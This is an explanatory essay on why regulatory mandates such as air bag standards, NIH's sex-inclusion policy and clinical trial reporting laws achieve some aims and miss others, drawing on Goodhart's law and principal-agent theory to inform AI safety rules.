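# Why regulatory mandates achieve some of their aims and not others, and what this means for AI safety rules

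## How a rule can meet one aim and miss another

A mandate is a binding requirement that a law, a regulator, a research funder or a journal places on people who do science or sell technology. Its makers usually have more than one aim, and they usually state their aims in the law itself, in its preamble or in official statements. A mandate can achieve one of these aims and miss another, even when nearly everyone obeys it. Economists and legal scholars have studied the reasons since the 1970s, mostly by looking at schools, factories, food and cars. Legislators now writing safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face the same difficulties.

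Air bags in American cars are a well-documented example. In 1991 Congress required them for both front seats in cars built from September 1997 and light trucks built from September 1998. The test for protecting unbelted occupants was a 30-mile-per-hour crash into a rigid barrier, using a dummy the size of an average adult man. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standard, estimated in its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) that air bags had saved 5,303 people by March 2000. By April of that year, its investigators had also confirmed that air bags had killed 158 people, 92 of them children. Most of these deaths happened in slow crashes that the victims would probably have survived without the air bag.

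An air bag pushes hardest in the first instant of inflation, so it is most dangerous to anyone already up against it, such as an infant in a rear-facing seat or an unbelted child thrown forward by braking. In The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, the law professor Cary Coglianese says manufacturers designed for the average man because the test dummy represented one. NHTSA gives a slightly different account, saying that what the victims shared was being close to the air bag, not their height, age or sex. The two explanations are compatible, because the dummy was large and sat much farther back than a small driver would, so manufacturers didn't have to find out what their air bags did to a child against the dashboard.

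The 2000 rule added dummies of a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old, and some of the new tests place them right against the dashboard or steering wheel. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, a review from 2010, counts more than 290 deaths from air bag inflation since 1990, but only one in 2008. The new tests were not the only cause of this decline, since manufacturers had already weakened many air bags in their 1998 models and a national campaign had persuaded parents to put children in the back seat. Meanwhile, the number of lives saved by air bags kept growing and reached 70,059 by the end of 2019, according to the official estimate in Becky Mueller's *Airbags*, a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The mandate was a success by any overall count, but for some years it was a failure for small children in the front seat.

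### From aim to outcome

A rule can miss its aim at any of several steps. Lawmakers turn the aim into a legal text, and someone turns the text into something measurable. The regulated party changes its behaviour in response, and the new behaviour produces an outcome, which may not be the one lawmakers intended.

Sometimes a rule is worded so that even full compliance doesn't achieve its aim. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI systems, meant to prevent discrimination. A model can still learn to discriminate by using zip codes, which correlate with race, so a developer could comply with the ban and sell a discriminatory product. The ban might even make discrimination worse if it kept developers from looking for bias.

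A well-written rule can still lead to a poor measurement. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) adopts the economist David Hemenway's division of a standard into a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers and a test. For air bags, the requirement was to protect people in the front seats, the criteria were injury limits such as a cap on chest acceleration, and the test was the barrier crash. The test covered only one body in one position, although the requirement applied to everyone in the front seats. Regulators cannot crash real people, so the air bag rule, like most mandates, needed a proxy, meaning something that a rule counts or tests because the aim itself is hard to observe.

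A rule's effect also depends on how people respond to it. They may ignore it, which is why the OECD's *Regulatory delivery* stresses that having a regulation is not enough. They may also meet the measure without doing the work it is meant to track. After American school systems attached high stakes to test scores, prosecutors in Atlanta charged about a dozen educators with cheating. Legal responses are more common and harder to object to, such as drilling students in exam technique or tuning an engine to the laboratory test cycle.

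Even when people do what a rule requires, the outcome may not change. Biomedical researchers, for example, can enrol both sexes in a study and never compare them. A rule can also become outdated. Gibson and Kenche (2024), in *Are regulations achieving their objectives?*, point out that markets and technology change after a rule takes effect, and that some rules were poorly specified to begin with.

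Governments seldom check whether a rule has had its intended effect. Gibson and Kenche report that about 90 percent of OECD members require officials to assess at least some rules before adoption, but only 60 percent require them to evaluate any afterwards. Only one member in four has a systematic requirement for such reviews. A mandate can therefore have good compliance figures for years without anyone knowing whether it works.

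### Four kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes rules that act on a firm's planning, acting or output stage. The stage a rule targets affects which step between the rule and its aim is most likely to fail.

A rule that requires a specific method governs what the firm does. For example, a law might require every new car to have a particular type of catalytic converter, a device that makes exhaust less toxic. An inspector can check this by looking under the car. But the regulator must know the right method for every firm in advance, and the rule may lock in a device that engineers could have improved on.

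A performance standard sets a result to be reached on a specified test and leaves the method open. The counterpart to the converter rule is a limit on tailpipe emissions. Since 1993 American presidents have told agencies to prefer performance standards, because firms know their own products better than officials do and can look for the cheapest solution. Coglianese objects in The Regulatory Review that this freedom is worth having only if the regulator can monitor the result, because firms will otherwise use it for their own ends, sometimes in ways that harm the public. Many rules fall between prescribing a method and prescribing a result. An American court observed that a duty to let drivers see in the dark differs little from a duty to fit lights. Montgomery and colleagues answer that infrared equipment might one day be cheaper, which is a fair defence of the looser wording.

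A management-based rule requires an organisation to write and follow its own plan for controlling a risk. American meat and poultry processors have had to do this since 1996, under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. The processor lists the hazards at every stage of production and identifies the points at which it can control them. It sets and monitors a limit for each point, corrects any deviation and keeps records of all this. Government inspectors may read the plan and records and take their own samples, but the processor does not need their approval before it starts.

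Coglianese and Lazer recommend this approach where firms differ a great deal and regulators have trouble monitoring outputs. Coglianese and Crum think AI fits that description. They argue that a general-purpose model has too many uses for a single prescribed design or a uniform performance test, although they would still put AI-assisted brakes through the ordinary test for brakes. But Coglianese and Lazer concede that "good management" is an ambiguous standard, and a regulator who cannot measure the outcome will also struggle to tell whether a well-written plan is a good one.

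Disclosure rules, such as laws that make companies report their emissions of toxic chemicals, require firms to publish information in the hope that others will act on it. Coglianese and Lazer do not treat disclosure as a separate kind of regulation. They argue that if the purpose is to inform the public, publication is the goal, and if the purpose is to make managers notice their own risks, the rule is a rudimentary form of management-based regulation. Treating disclosure separately is still useful in practice, because when lawmakers hope for more than an informed public, the result depends on customers, investors or journalists, and the rule places no duty on any of them.

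### Goodhart's law

Any rule a government picks requires someone to check something, and people behave differently once they know what is being checked. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who formulated it in 1975 while working on monetary policy at the Bank of England. He argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*.

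*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on how AI could cause catastrophe, points out that even if a proxy and a goal have gone together in the past, the action with the best expected score on the proxy may not be the best action for the goal. The paper cites earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant on how this happens. Selecting for high scores may pick out lucky measurement errors, or it may push people into situations where the old relationship no longer holds. Neither mechanism makes every proxy harmful, but a designer has to test the proxy under the kind of pressure the rule will create.

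How badly a proxy fails depends on how its errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimising general-purpose AI, summarises a mathematical result about a goal G and a proxy M. If very large discrepancies between the two are rare compared with very large values of G, the options that score highest on M are mostly good ones. As large discrepancies become more common, top scores increasingly reflect large errors, and the correlation between M and G among the top scorers falls towards zero. Further pressure on the proxy then achieves nothing, which is the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, the correlation turns negative, so further pressure reduces the expected value of G. A regulator will rarely know the distribution of errors beforehand, but the result suggests that a proxy that worked well as a statistic may fail once market access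 depends on it.

*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the law's history reposted on a central banking blog, observes that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it. They may therefore go easy on manipulation they have noticed.

### Rewarding one task among several

Goodhart's law concerns the link between a measure and the thing it stands for. A mandate can also help or harm things it does not measure. The standard treatment is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which considers a principal, such as an employer, who wants several things from an agent but can measure only some of them. Its main illustration is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever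 the exam covered.

The model shows what the disagreement turns on. Take an agent with two tasks and write e₁ and e₂ for the effort spent on each. The agent's cost is

½(e₁² + e₂²) + k·e₁·e₂

where k, a number between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If k is positive, work on one task makes the other more costly, as when both compete for the same hours. If k is negative, work on one makes the other cheaper. Suppose also that the agent gains 1 per unit of effort on each task before any rule exists, from professional pride or from customers. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that teachers will do some unmeasured work without extra pay.

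The agent adds effort to a task until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. The last unit costs e₁ + k·e₂ on task 1 and e₂ + k·e₁ on task 2. Setting both equal to 1 gives an effort of 1/(1 + k) on each task. If the principal then pays 0.5 more per unit for task 1, the measured task, the first condition becomes e₁ + k·e₂ = 1.5, the second is unchanged, and the efforts change as follows.

| Interaction between the tasks | e₁ and e₂ before | e₁ and e₂ after |
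|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 (they compete) | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.33 and 0.33 |
| k = 0 (independent) | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 |
| k = −0.5 (they help each other) | 2 and 2 | 2.67 and 2.33 |

So the same reward can harm an unmeasured task, help it or have no effect on it. A fine for neglecting task 1 would work the same way as the bonus. The reward can be worthwhile even when it harms task 2. With k = 0.5, the principal gains two units of task 1 for every unit of task 2 lost, which is a net gain unless a unit of task 2 is worth more than twice as much as a unit of task 1. Larger rewards are riskier, because at a bonus of 1 instead of 0.5 the agent stops work on task 2 altogether.

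Holmstrom and Milgrom use an extreme case to explain why so many contracts contain no bonus. A homeowner wants a builder to finish on time, which is easy to measure, and to be careful and helpful, which is hard to measure. If the builder can move attention freely between the two, any bonus for punctuality will lead him to shift all of it away from care. If a job done without care is worthless, the best contract is a fixed fee. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities competing with it for the worker's attention become harder to measure. Besides changing rewards, an employer can restrict competing activities, monitor quality directly, or give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

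The model does not determine the value of k, which depends on the facts of a real mandate and can differ between firms under the same rule. A company whose few safety engineers must also write the compliance reports probably has a positive k. A laboratory that buys an instrument for one required measurement, and can then make others cheaply, has a negative k.

### Four questions about any mandate

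To find out where a mandate failed, or why it worked, one can start with what its text required, which is often narrower than the accompanying speeches suggested. One can then check what was measured and who measured it. American carmakers certify their own models against the air bag standard, and the regulator can run the same tests, but for years neither had to test with a child-sized dummy.

The third question is what happened when someone breached the duty. A duty needs an enforcement hook, a point at which someone can check compliance and attach a consequence to non-compliance. Some hooks are preconditions, duties that someone checks before the regulated party may publish, sell or deploy. Others are informal but still work. British law obliges departments to review many of their regulations within five years, yet Gibson and Kenche report that departments complete fewer than 40 percent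 of the reviews on time. Australia relies on a cabinet policy instead of a statute, and close to 100 percent of its required reviews get done. Australia requires fewer reviews, but Gibson and Kenche attribute its completion rate to pressure from the prime minister on ministers who fall behind.

The last question is who paid for the mandate and who was harmed. A firm that pays for its own compliance has reason to comply in the cheapest way the text allows. If it takes the money or staff from unmeasured safety work, the mandate belongs in the first row of the table above. People outside the firm can also bear the burden. Car buyers paid for the air bags, and the people harmed by the gap in the test were mostly children.

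## Including both sexes in biomedical research

Until the 1990s, clinical trials enrolled mostly men, and laboratory scientists worked mostly with male animals. Two American mandates aimed to change this. Congress introduced the first, for clinical research, in 1993. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, introduced the second, for animal studies, in 2016. Researchers now include females far more often, but most still don't analyse their results by sex, although learning how the sexes differ was one of the main reasons for including females.

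### From trials to laboratory animals

The NIH Revitalization Act of 1993 required federally funded clinical studies to include women. The worry was that doctors were giving women drugs studied mainly in men. Undark's *The Future of Sex as a Biological Variable in Health Research* (2026) gives the sleeping pill zolpidem as an example. Women break it down more slowly than men, which may leave them drowsy the next day. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration recommended different doses for women and men.

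The Act did not cover animals. Beery and Zucker surveyed papers from 2009 in ten fields of biology. Among animal studies that used a single sex, male-only studies outnumbered female-only ones in eight of the ten fields, and by 5.5 to 1 in neuroscience (summarised in McGregor, Hasnain and colleagues, 2016, *How to study the impact of sex and gender in medical research*). Many scientists avoided females because they expected the hormonal cycle to make measurements noisier, but reviews of the mouse data found that females were no more variable than males, and less variable on several traits.

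In 2014 NIH's director, Francis Collins, and the head of its women's health office, Janine Clayton, announced in *Nature* that they meant to change this. In a request for comments that September, which the Woodruff Lab has reposted, NIH acknowledged that inclusion might not be enough, because data "may not be analyzed or disaggregated by sex" even when a study includes both sexes. Afterward, many studies included both sexes but did not analyze their data by sex.

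### What the 2016 policy requires

The policy, known as Sex as a Biological Variable, has applied to grant applications since 25 January 2016. NIH (2015) expects applicants to factor sex into "research designs, analyses, and reporting" in studies of humans and other vertebrates. The policy statement uses the word "must" only once, to require a strong justification from anyone proposing to study only one sex, and states the rest as an expectation.

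Researchers disagree about whether NIH expects scientists to analyse results by sex. Woitowich, Beery and Woodruff (2020), in *A 10-year follow-up study of sex inclusion in the biological sciences*, say it does not and call the contrary belief a common misconception. But White, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2021), in *The Integration of Sex and Gender Considerations Into Biomedical Research*, list collecting, analysing and reporting data separately by sex among NIH's expectations. Clayton, whose office developed the policy, co-wrote that paper. Woitowich has since co-written a paper that treats analysis by sex as something the policy intended.

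Some of this dispute is about the word "analysis", which can mean recording and publishing figures for each sex, or also testing statistically whether the sexes responded differently. In its guidance, NIH asks researchers for a plan that "at a minimum" collects data separately by sex, and asks them to report whether their analyses detected sex differences. NIH adds in its *Questions & Answers* that it does not expect every study to be able to detect a difference of a particular size. The most natural reading is that researchers should collect and normally report data separately by sex, but that a formal comparison is optional.

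In the same answers, NIH promised something broader, to ensure that researchers examined the influence of sex across all of biomedical research, which a list of expectations could hardly guarantee. White and colleagues note a firmer requirement: since 2017, NIH has required researchers running large late-stage (phase 3) trials to submit valid analyses by sex to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register.

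### More females, but little more analysis per study

Woitowich and colleagues repeated the 2009 survey ten years later. They compared the 841 articles from 2009 with 720 articles on mammals from 34 of the same journals, usually the first 20 eligible articles each journal published in 2019. The share of studies using both sexes rose from 28% to 49%. In neuroscience it rose from 29% to 63%, and in immunology from 16% to 46%. But among the studies that used both sexes, the share that analysed data by sex was 50% in 2009 and 42% in 2019, a difference that was not statistically significant.

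The share of all articles that analysed data by sex rose from 14% in 2009 (117 of 841) to 21% in 2019 (151 of 720). It rose because more studies included both sexes, while the fraction of those studies that analysed their data by sex stayed roughly the same. Researchers' treatment of the females they included did not improve. More than a quarter of the 2019 articles that used both sexes did not report how many of each there were, and in neuroscience, where inclusion had grown fastest, about half did not.

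In 2026, Warden and colleagues at Northwestern University reported a more direct check on NIH's own grantees. They examined 574 papers from projects funded in 2017 and 2018 through R01 grants, NIH's standard award for independent research. *Much Progress Needed Planning Research to Consider Sex as a Biological Variable* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that 350 of the papers included both sexes and 155 analysed data by sex. Animal studies did worse than human studies. The university's press release, *Fewer than half of NIH-funded studies break down findings by sex*, mistakenly describes the 61% that included both sexes as the share that "consider sex as a biological variable", which shows how easily a proxy such as inclusion can replace the aim.

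### Tests that don't test the difference

*Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* (Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney, 2021) examined the statistics in 147 of the 151 articles from 2019 that had analysed data by sex, excluding four that turned out to have data from only one sex. In 92 of the 147, the design allowed a test of whether a treatment, or another factor such as age, affected males and females differently, but only 27 tested for this. Of the 53 articles that claimed such a sex-specific effect, 16 presented proper evidence for it.

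The usual mistake was to test the treatment separately in each sex and compare which results were statistically significant. Suppose a drug lowers a pain score by 5 points in females and 3 points in males, each with a standard error of 2. By convention, an effect is significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The effect in females is significant (5/2 = 2.5) and the effect in males is not (3/2 = 1.5), so a careless researcher reports that the drug works only in females. But the difference between the two effects is 2 points, with a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. The difference is only about 0.7 times its standard error, so the experiment provides no good evidence that the sexes responded differently.

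Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney also found that in 54 of the 147 articles, researchers pooled males and females for at least some analyses, and in almost half of these they did so without first checking for a difference. Pooling can hide real differences, the opposite problem to the false ones that the faulty test produces.

False claims of sex differences may be becoming more common. Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, sampled 200 articles from 2019 to 2023 whose titles announced a sex-dependent effect. Only 48 backed the title with a suitable test, and 18 reported a test that contradicted it. Papers in highly ranked journals did no better than others. Most of the researchers who made unsupported claims never ran the comparison, so those claims are not necessarily wrong. Even so, some of these researchers recommended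 different treatment for men and women, including in suicide prevention.

Olivier and colleagues suspect that funders' policies have made this worse, because they encourage researchers to report each sex separately but don't require a comparison. They can't show this, because every article in their sample appeared after the policies took effect. Their suspicion is still reasonable, since running two separate tests is the easiest way to comply if a funder asks for results by sex and nobody checks the method.

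### The *Nature* checklist

Journals can check things that funders can't, because they see the finished work before it is published. In 2013, *Nature* introduced a reporting checklist that requires authors to state the sex of their subjects. *The male default prevails in biomedical research* (Swift-Gallant, Galea and Cahill, 2026) examined all 513 articles on humans, other vertebrates or cell lines that *Nature* published in 2025. Of these articles, 82% reported sex, 62.6% included both sexes, and only 7.4% (38 articles) treated sex as a variable of interest in any of their analyses.

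Inclusion was also often incomplete or poorly reported. Of the 321 articles that included both sexes, 146 gave no sample sizes by sex, and 58 began with both sexes but used only one in later experiments. Male-only and female-only studies were about equally common. But nearly half of the female-only studies concerned conditions specific to females, such as ovarian disorders, while 48 of the 54 male-only studies concerned conditions that affect both sexes. Some authors still gave female hormones as their reason for using males.

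The 7.4% does not mean that analysis has collapsed since 2019, because the surveys counted different things.

| Articles surveyed | Number | Both sexes included | Analysed by sex, among those with both | Analysed by sex, among all | What counted as analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology journals, 2009 | 841 | 28% | 50% | 14% | Separate results, or sex anywhere in the statistical model |
| Biology journals, 2019 | 720 | 49% | 42% | 21% | The same |
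| Papers from NIH grants of 2017 and 2018 | 574 | 61% | 44% | 27% | Analysis of data by sex |
| *Nature*, 2025 | 513 | 63% | 12% | 7% | Sex as a variable of interest, not merely a factor to adjust for |

In 2022 the publisher of *Nature* introduced stricter rules at four sister journals, including one requiring data broken down by sex. It did not apply them to *Nature* itself, and Swift-Gallant and colleagues could not find out why. Their survey covers only *Nature*, so it can't show whether the stricter rules work better.

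### Why inclusion is easier to enforce

A grant reviewer can quickly see whether an application proposes to use both male and female mice. If it doesn't and gives no justification, the reviewer can mark it down. This happens before NIH pays, so including both sexes is almost a precondition for funding. Researchers do the analysis years later, after the panel has dispersed and the money has been spent. *Targeting Neuroinflammation After Traumatic Brain Injury*, a 2026 review, criticizes weak enforcement for letting studies depart from the plans that funders approved.

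The penalty is mild even at the application stage. In a survey of NIH reviewers covered by Medical Xpress (2018), most thought the policy worthwhile, but one commented that sex "was not usually a score-driving consideration". Canadian reviewers, by contrast, have had to comment since 2018 on how well each proposal deals with sex and gender. Canadian applicants had already learned what to write. The share of applications that reported integrating sex rose from 22% in 2011 to 83% in 2019, according to *The new paradox of women’s health research*, a far steeper rise than any in the published literature.

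Judging an analysis also takes statistical skill, which reviewers and editors may lack as much as authors do. Comparing the sexes well can require more animals, too. If an experiment gives a drug to 10 of 20 male mice and 10 of 20 female mice, the estimate of the drug's average effect compares 20 treated mice with 20 untreated ones. The estimate of the sex difference in that effect compares four groups of ten, and its variance is four times as large. Detecting a sex difference as big as the drug's average effect as reliably as the average effect itself would therefore take about 160 mice, and detecting one half as big would take about 640.

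Simply including both sexes takes far fewer resources. A laboratory can usually replace half its males with females without using more animals, provided it accounts for sex in the statistical analysis. Researchers surveyed for *Developing the evidence-base to inform policy on inclusive research design* often feared that they would need more animals, despite good evidence that better statistical methods can avoid the need.

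NIH answered "Maybe" when asked whether costs would rise. Since 2013 it has offered some grantees extra money to study sex differences, but otherwise a researcher must fit the additional animals into the grant budget, where they compete with other experiments much as tasks compete in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Neglecting the analysis harms patients, as well as other scientists who repeat work because a paper omitted whether its authors had looked for a difference.

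The Northwestern team wants publishers, editors and peer reviewers to take responsibility, and does not think NIH should police individual laboratories (Eglovitch 2026, *Fewer than half of NIH-funded studies analyze sex differences*). Journals already play this role in trial registration. *Nature*'s experience suggests that this would help only if journals checked the analysis as well as the checklist.

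### How much the policy itself achieved

None of these surveys can show how much of the rise in inclusion the NIH policy caused. Woitowich and colleagues compared two years a decade apart without a control group, and journals adopted several sets of reporting guidelines in between. The policy also first affected grants from the 2017 budget year, and most of the 2019 articles came out between January and April, so many of the experiments had probably begun under earlier grants or without NIH money.

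Comparing papers with and without NIH funding is more informative. Mamlouk and colleagues did this for neuroscience in 2020 (cited by Olivier and colleagues) and found that sex bias varied with the journal and the type of subject but not with reported NIH funding. That is evidence against a strong direct effect, but an indirect one is still possible, since other funders copied the policy and NIH may have changed habits well beyond its own grantees. *Redesigning medicine*, a 2025 review, describes a cross-national study by Kim and colleagues in which countries with stronger rules and dedicated funding produced more research that took sex and gender into account, though those countries may already have been more interested in the subject.

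One can also reasonably argue that a low rate of analysis is not a failure. Including females makes a finding more likely to hold for both sexes even if nobody compares them, and that was one of NIH's aims. Olivier and colleagues think that effects truly confined to one sex are probably rare, and that bad evidence for them could keep patients from the best treatment. Requiring every laboratory to test every measurement for a sex difference would produce many false positives. Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney describe one study that made 90 comparisons and found five significant differences, about as many as would be expected by chance alone.

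This argument would excuse researchers who had considered the question and decided against a comparison, but few seem to have done so. In two of the 720 articles from 2019, the researchers explained that they had combined the data because they found no sex differences. In 24 of the 574 papers by NIH grantees, they gave a reason for how they included or analysed the sexes. A rule requiring an explanation would burden researchers less than one requiring a comparison, and an editor with no statistical training could enforce it.

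### The policy since 2025

The 2016 policy is still in force, although for a time in 2025 many scientists thought it had ended. On 20 January President Trump ordered federal agencies to recognise only two sexes and to remove material promoting "gender ideology". NIH's pages on the policy went offline within days. An NIH employee told Undark that this was because the documents were full of the word "gender". In February, *NIH appears to archive policy requiring female animals in studies* (López Lloreda, 2025) reported that NIH had labelled the policy a "historic document". Two days later the label had disappeared from the policy page, but not from the guidance.

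The wording of the NIH statement has not changed since 2015. A copy that the health department updated in July 2026 contains the same expectation and the same requirement for justification. The separate rules on women in clinical research also remain in place. NIH revised their terminology in August 2025 and described the rules as "substantially unchanged" (NIH, 2025).

Some applicants told Undark that they now choose their words carefully because "female" and "women" have appeared on lists of terms that federal agencies want to avoid. As of March 2026, about 800 pages were still missing from the website of NIH's women's health office, which had offered courses and advice on research methods. NIH thus still requires researchers to include both sexes but has withdrawn much of its help with analysing results by sex. However, Olivier and colleagues found that some of NIH's training materials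 recommended the faulty test.

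## Reporting clinical trials and sharing research data

A decade before NIH adopted its policy on sex, medical journals made registering clinical trials a condition of publication, and registrations jumped within months. Researchers have been much less reliable about duties that fall due after a study ends, such as posting a trial's results or giving other scientists the data. But they do perform some post-study duties when a funder can hold back their next payment, so timing doesn't fully explain the difference.

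### Registration as a condition of publication

If a company runs ten trials of a drug and publishes only the three that went well, doctors will think too highly of the drug. A public register lets outsiders see that the other seven took place and ask what happened, although it cannot force anyone to publish them.

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represents several leading medical journals, announced that those journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. Researchers had to register any trial that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 before they enrolled the first participant. They had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way. *The ICMJE and URM* reports that only one existing register, the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, met the editors' criteria.

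Bhatt (2008) recalls in *Registration of clinical trials* that drug companies and researchers resisted at first because they feared that registration would be burdensome and stifle competition. They registered anyway, and *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) found that the register grew by 73% in five months, from 13,153 trials to 22,714. Registrations on a Japanese register also peaked around September 2005, which *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* attributes mainly to the journals' announcement. This explanation is convincing because the two countries had different laws but the same journals. Much of the peak was probably a backlog, though, since monthly registrations in Japan soon fell below 40 and stayed there for about two and a half years.

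The journals' rule makes registration a precondition for publication, like the official approval that a car model needs before a manufacturer may sell it in Europe. Registering also takes little work, because a trial's written plan already contains most of the required information. But a precondition works only if someone enforces it. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials published in ten leading journals were unregistered, although the editors could have rejected them.

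### The American law on trial results

Registering a trial makes its existence public but doesn't disclose its results. In section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, Congress required sponsors to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov as well. A sponsor is the organisation or person in charge of a trial, often a drug company or a university. The deadline is generally one year after researchers take the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. The law covers most trials of the drugs and devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but excludes phase 1 trials, which are small, early safety studies, and feasibility studies of devices.

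For ten years people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A regulation that took effect in January 2017 settled most of these disputes, and the first results under it were due a year later. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked whether sponsors were complying. They downloaded the whole register, applied the regulation's criteria to each of its 316,342 entries, and removed trials with official permission to delay reporting. This left 4,209 trials whose results were due by 16 September 2019.

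Sponsors had reported results for 2,686 of these trials (63.8%) and had done so on time for 1,722 (40.9%). Of the 2,487 breaches, 964 were late reports and 1,523 were trials with no results. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018. DeVito and colleagues estimated that half the trials had results by 59 days after the deadline, so a two-month grace period would have raised compliance only from about 41% to 50%.

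Waiting longer makes more of a difference. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (December 2025) followed 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017, including many that the law does not cover. Researchers had made results public in some form for 58% of them within two years and for 81% within five. Most of these results appeared in journals, and only 46% of the trials had a summary in a register. Some trials that seem unreported have therefore published outside a register or will report later, but about a fifth had still reported nothing after five years.

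Journal articles are an imperfect substitute for results posted on a trial register. DeVito and colleagues cite earlier research showing that results on ClinicalTrials.gov are often more complete than those in the published article, and that many trials report results only on the register.

### Fines that nobody has paid

The law gives FDA strong enforcement powers. If FDA finds a violation, it sends the sponsor a formal notice of noncompliance. A sponsor that doesn't correct the violation within 30 days faces a fine of up to $10,000 a day, which the government has since raised for inflation. Even at the original rate, a year's delay could cost $3.65 million. Yet in July 2026, FDA's public table of enforcement actions, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, listed only eight formal notices and no fines.

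FDA usually starts with a less formal letter, called a pre-notice, asking the sponsor to check its records and submit anything missing. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026, or about 18 a year. In March 2026 FDA identified more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results or hadn't finished the register's quality review. At 18 pre-notices a year, sending one for each trial would take more than 160 years.

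The letters seem to work when FDA sends them. Acceleron Pharma, which had ignored an earlier letter, received the first formal notice in April 2021 and posted its trial's negative results within a day, according to Regulatory Focus' *Another drug firm faces potential fines*. By December 2023 FDA had issued five formal notices and resolved all five cases without a fine.

Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned FDA in 2023 to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who still failed to comply. FDA (2024) replied that it would publish its pre-notices but would not commit to a number. It explained that staff must check confidential documents by hand because no software can reliably identify which trials the law covers. The agency must prove a violation to impose a fine, and the sponsor can demand a hearing and then appeal twice, the second time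 to a federal court. FDA would rather use its limited staff time for work with a more direct effect on public health, such as following up inspections of clinical trials.

FDA also said that more than 430 inspections had found few violations of the reporting rules. This is hard to reconcile with DeVito and colleagues' figures unless the sponsors FDA inspects are unusually well organised. They may well be, since a drug company preparing to seek approval has more reason to keep its records in order than a university doctor running a single trial.

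The agency's reasons justify its caution about fines better than they justify sending so few warning letters. A warning requires no hearing, and FDA has found a way to send warnings without first checking every trial. On 30 March 2026, it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers who appeared to have missed the deadline, asking them to comply voluntarily. FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the trials the law very probably covers had no results on the register.

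That implies about 70% had results, compared with 64% in 2019, but the increase may not reflect better behaviour. None of the trials in the 2019 study had been due for more than about 20 months, while FDA's figure may include older trials, which have had longer to report. FDA hasn't disclosed which years its figure covers, as King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) points out. The agency also didn't give a figure for reporting on time.

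FDA has continued to write to individual companies, sending noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). One of the letters to Duchesnay concerns a trial of a drug for nausea and vomiting in pregnant adolescents. When results like these go unreported, doctors must treat young patients without evidence that researchers have already collected, and the participants have taken part for little benefit to anyone.

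### Concealment or disorganisation

In the FDA's April 2026 announcement, commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. In FDA Law Blog's view, broken internal processes are a more common cause of unreported results. This matters because a threat of fines should deter concealment, while a disorganised sponsor may need reminders and trained staff.

The data from 2019 mostly support the blog's explanation. Companies reported on time more often (50%) than other non-government sponsors (34%) or US government bodies (31%), according to Fierce Biotech's *More than half clinical trials still hidden from public view*. Government bodies have no share price to protect. After adjusting for other trial characteristics, DeVito and colleagues found that the sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the smallest sponsors' odds of reporting on time. A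 large sponsor can employ staff who do little besides report results, but a small one may have to learn the system for a single trial.

Once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, which fits concealment better. Companies may meet deadlines for results they are willing to publish and be slow with the rest, although the study did not examine whether the missing results were unfavourable.

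Companies also face a check that most university researchers don't. When they apply to sell a drug, they must certify to FDA that they have complied with the reporting law, as McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* notes, so reporting is partly a condition of seeking approval. Under the same law, agencies such as NIH are supposed to verify that researchers running publicly funded trials have reported their results before releasing more grant money. But the health department's inspector general audited 72 NIH-funded trials in 2022 and found that results were late or missing for about half, and that NIH had continued to fund the researchers responsible.

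European regulators have similar difficulties. Since 2022, an EU regulation has required sponsors to submit a summary of results and a plain-language summary to a central database. Fewer than half of the phase 2 to 4 drug trials due to report had fully complied on time, according to Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026). Some sponsors had uploaded a document that gave no outcome data or described the results as still under analysis. A regulator that only counted uploads would record those sponsors as compliant.

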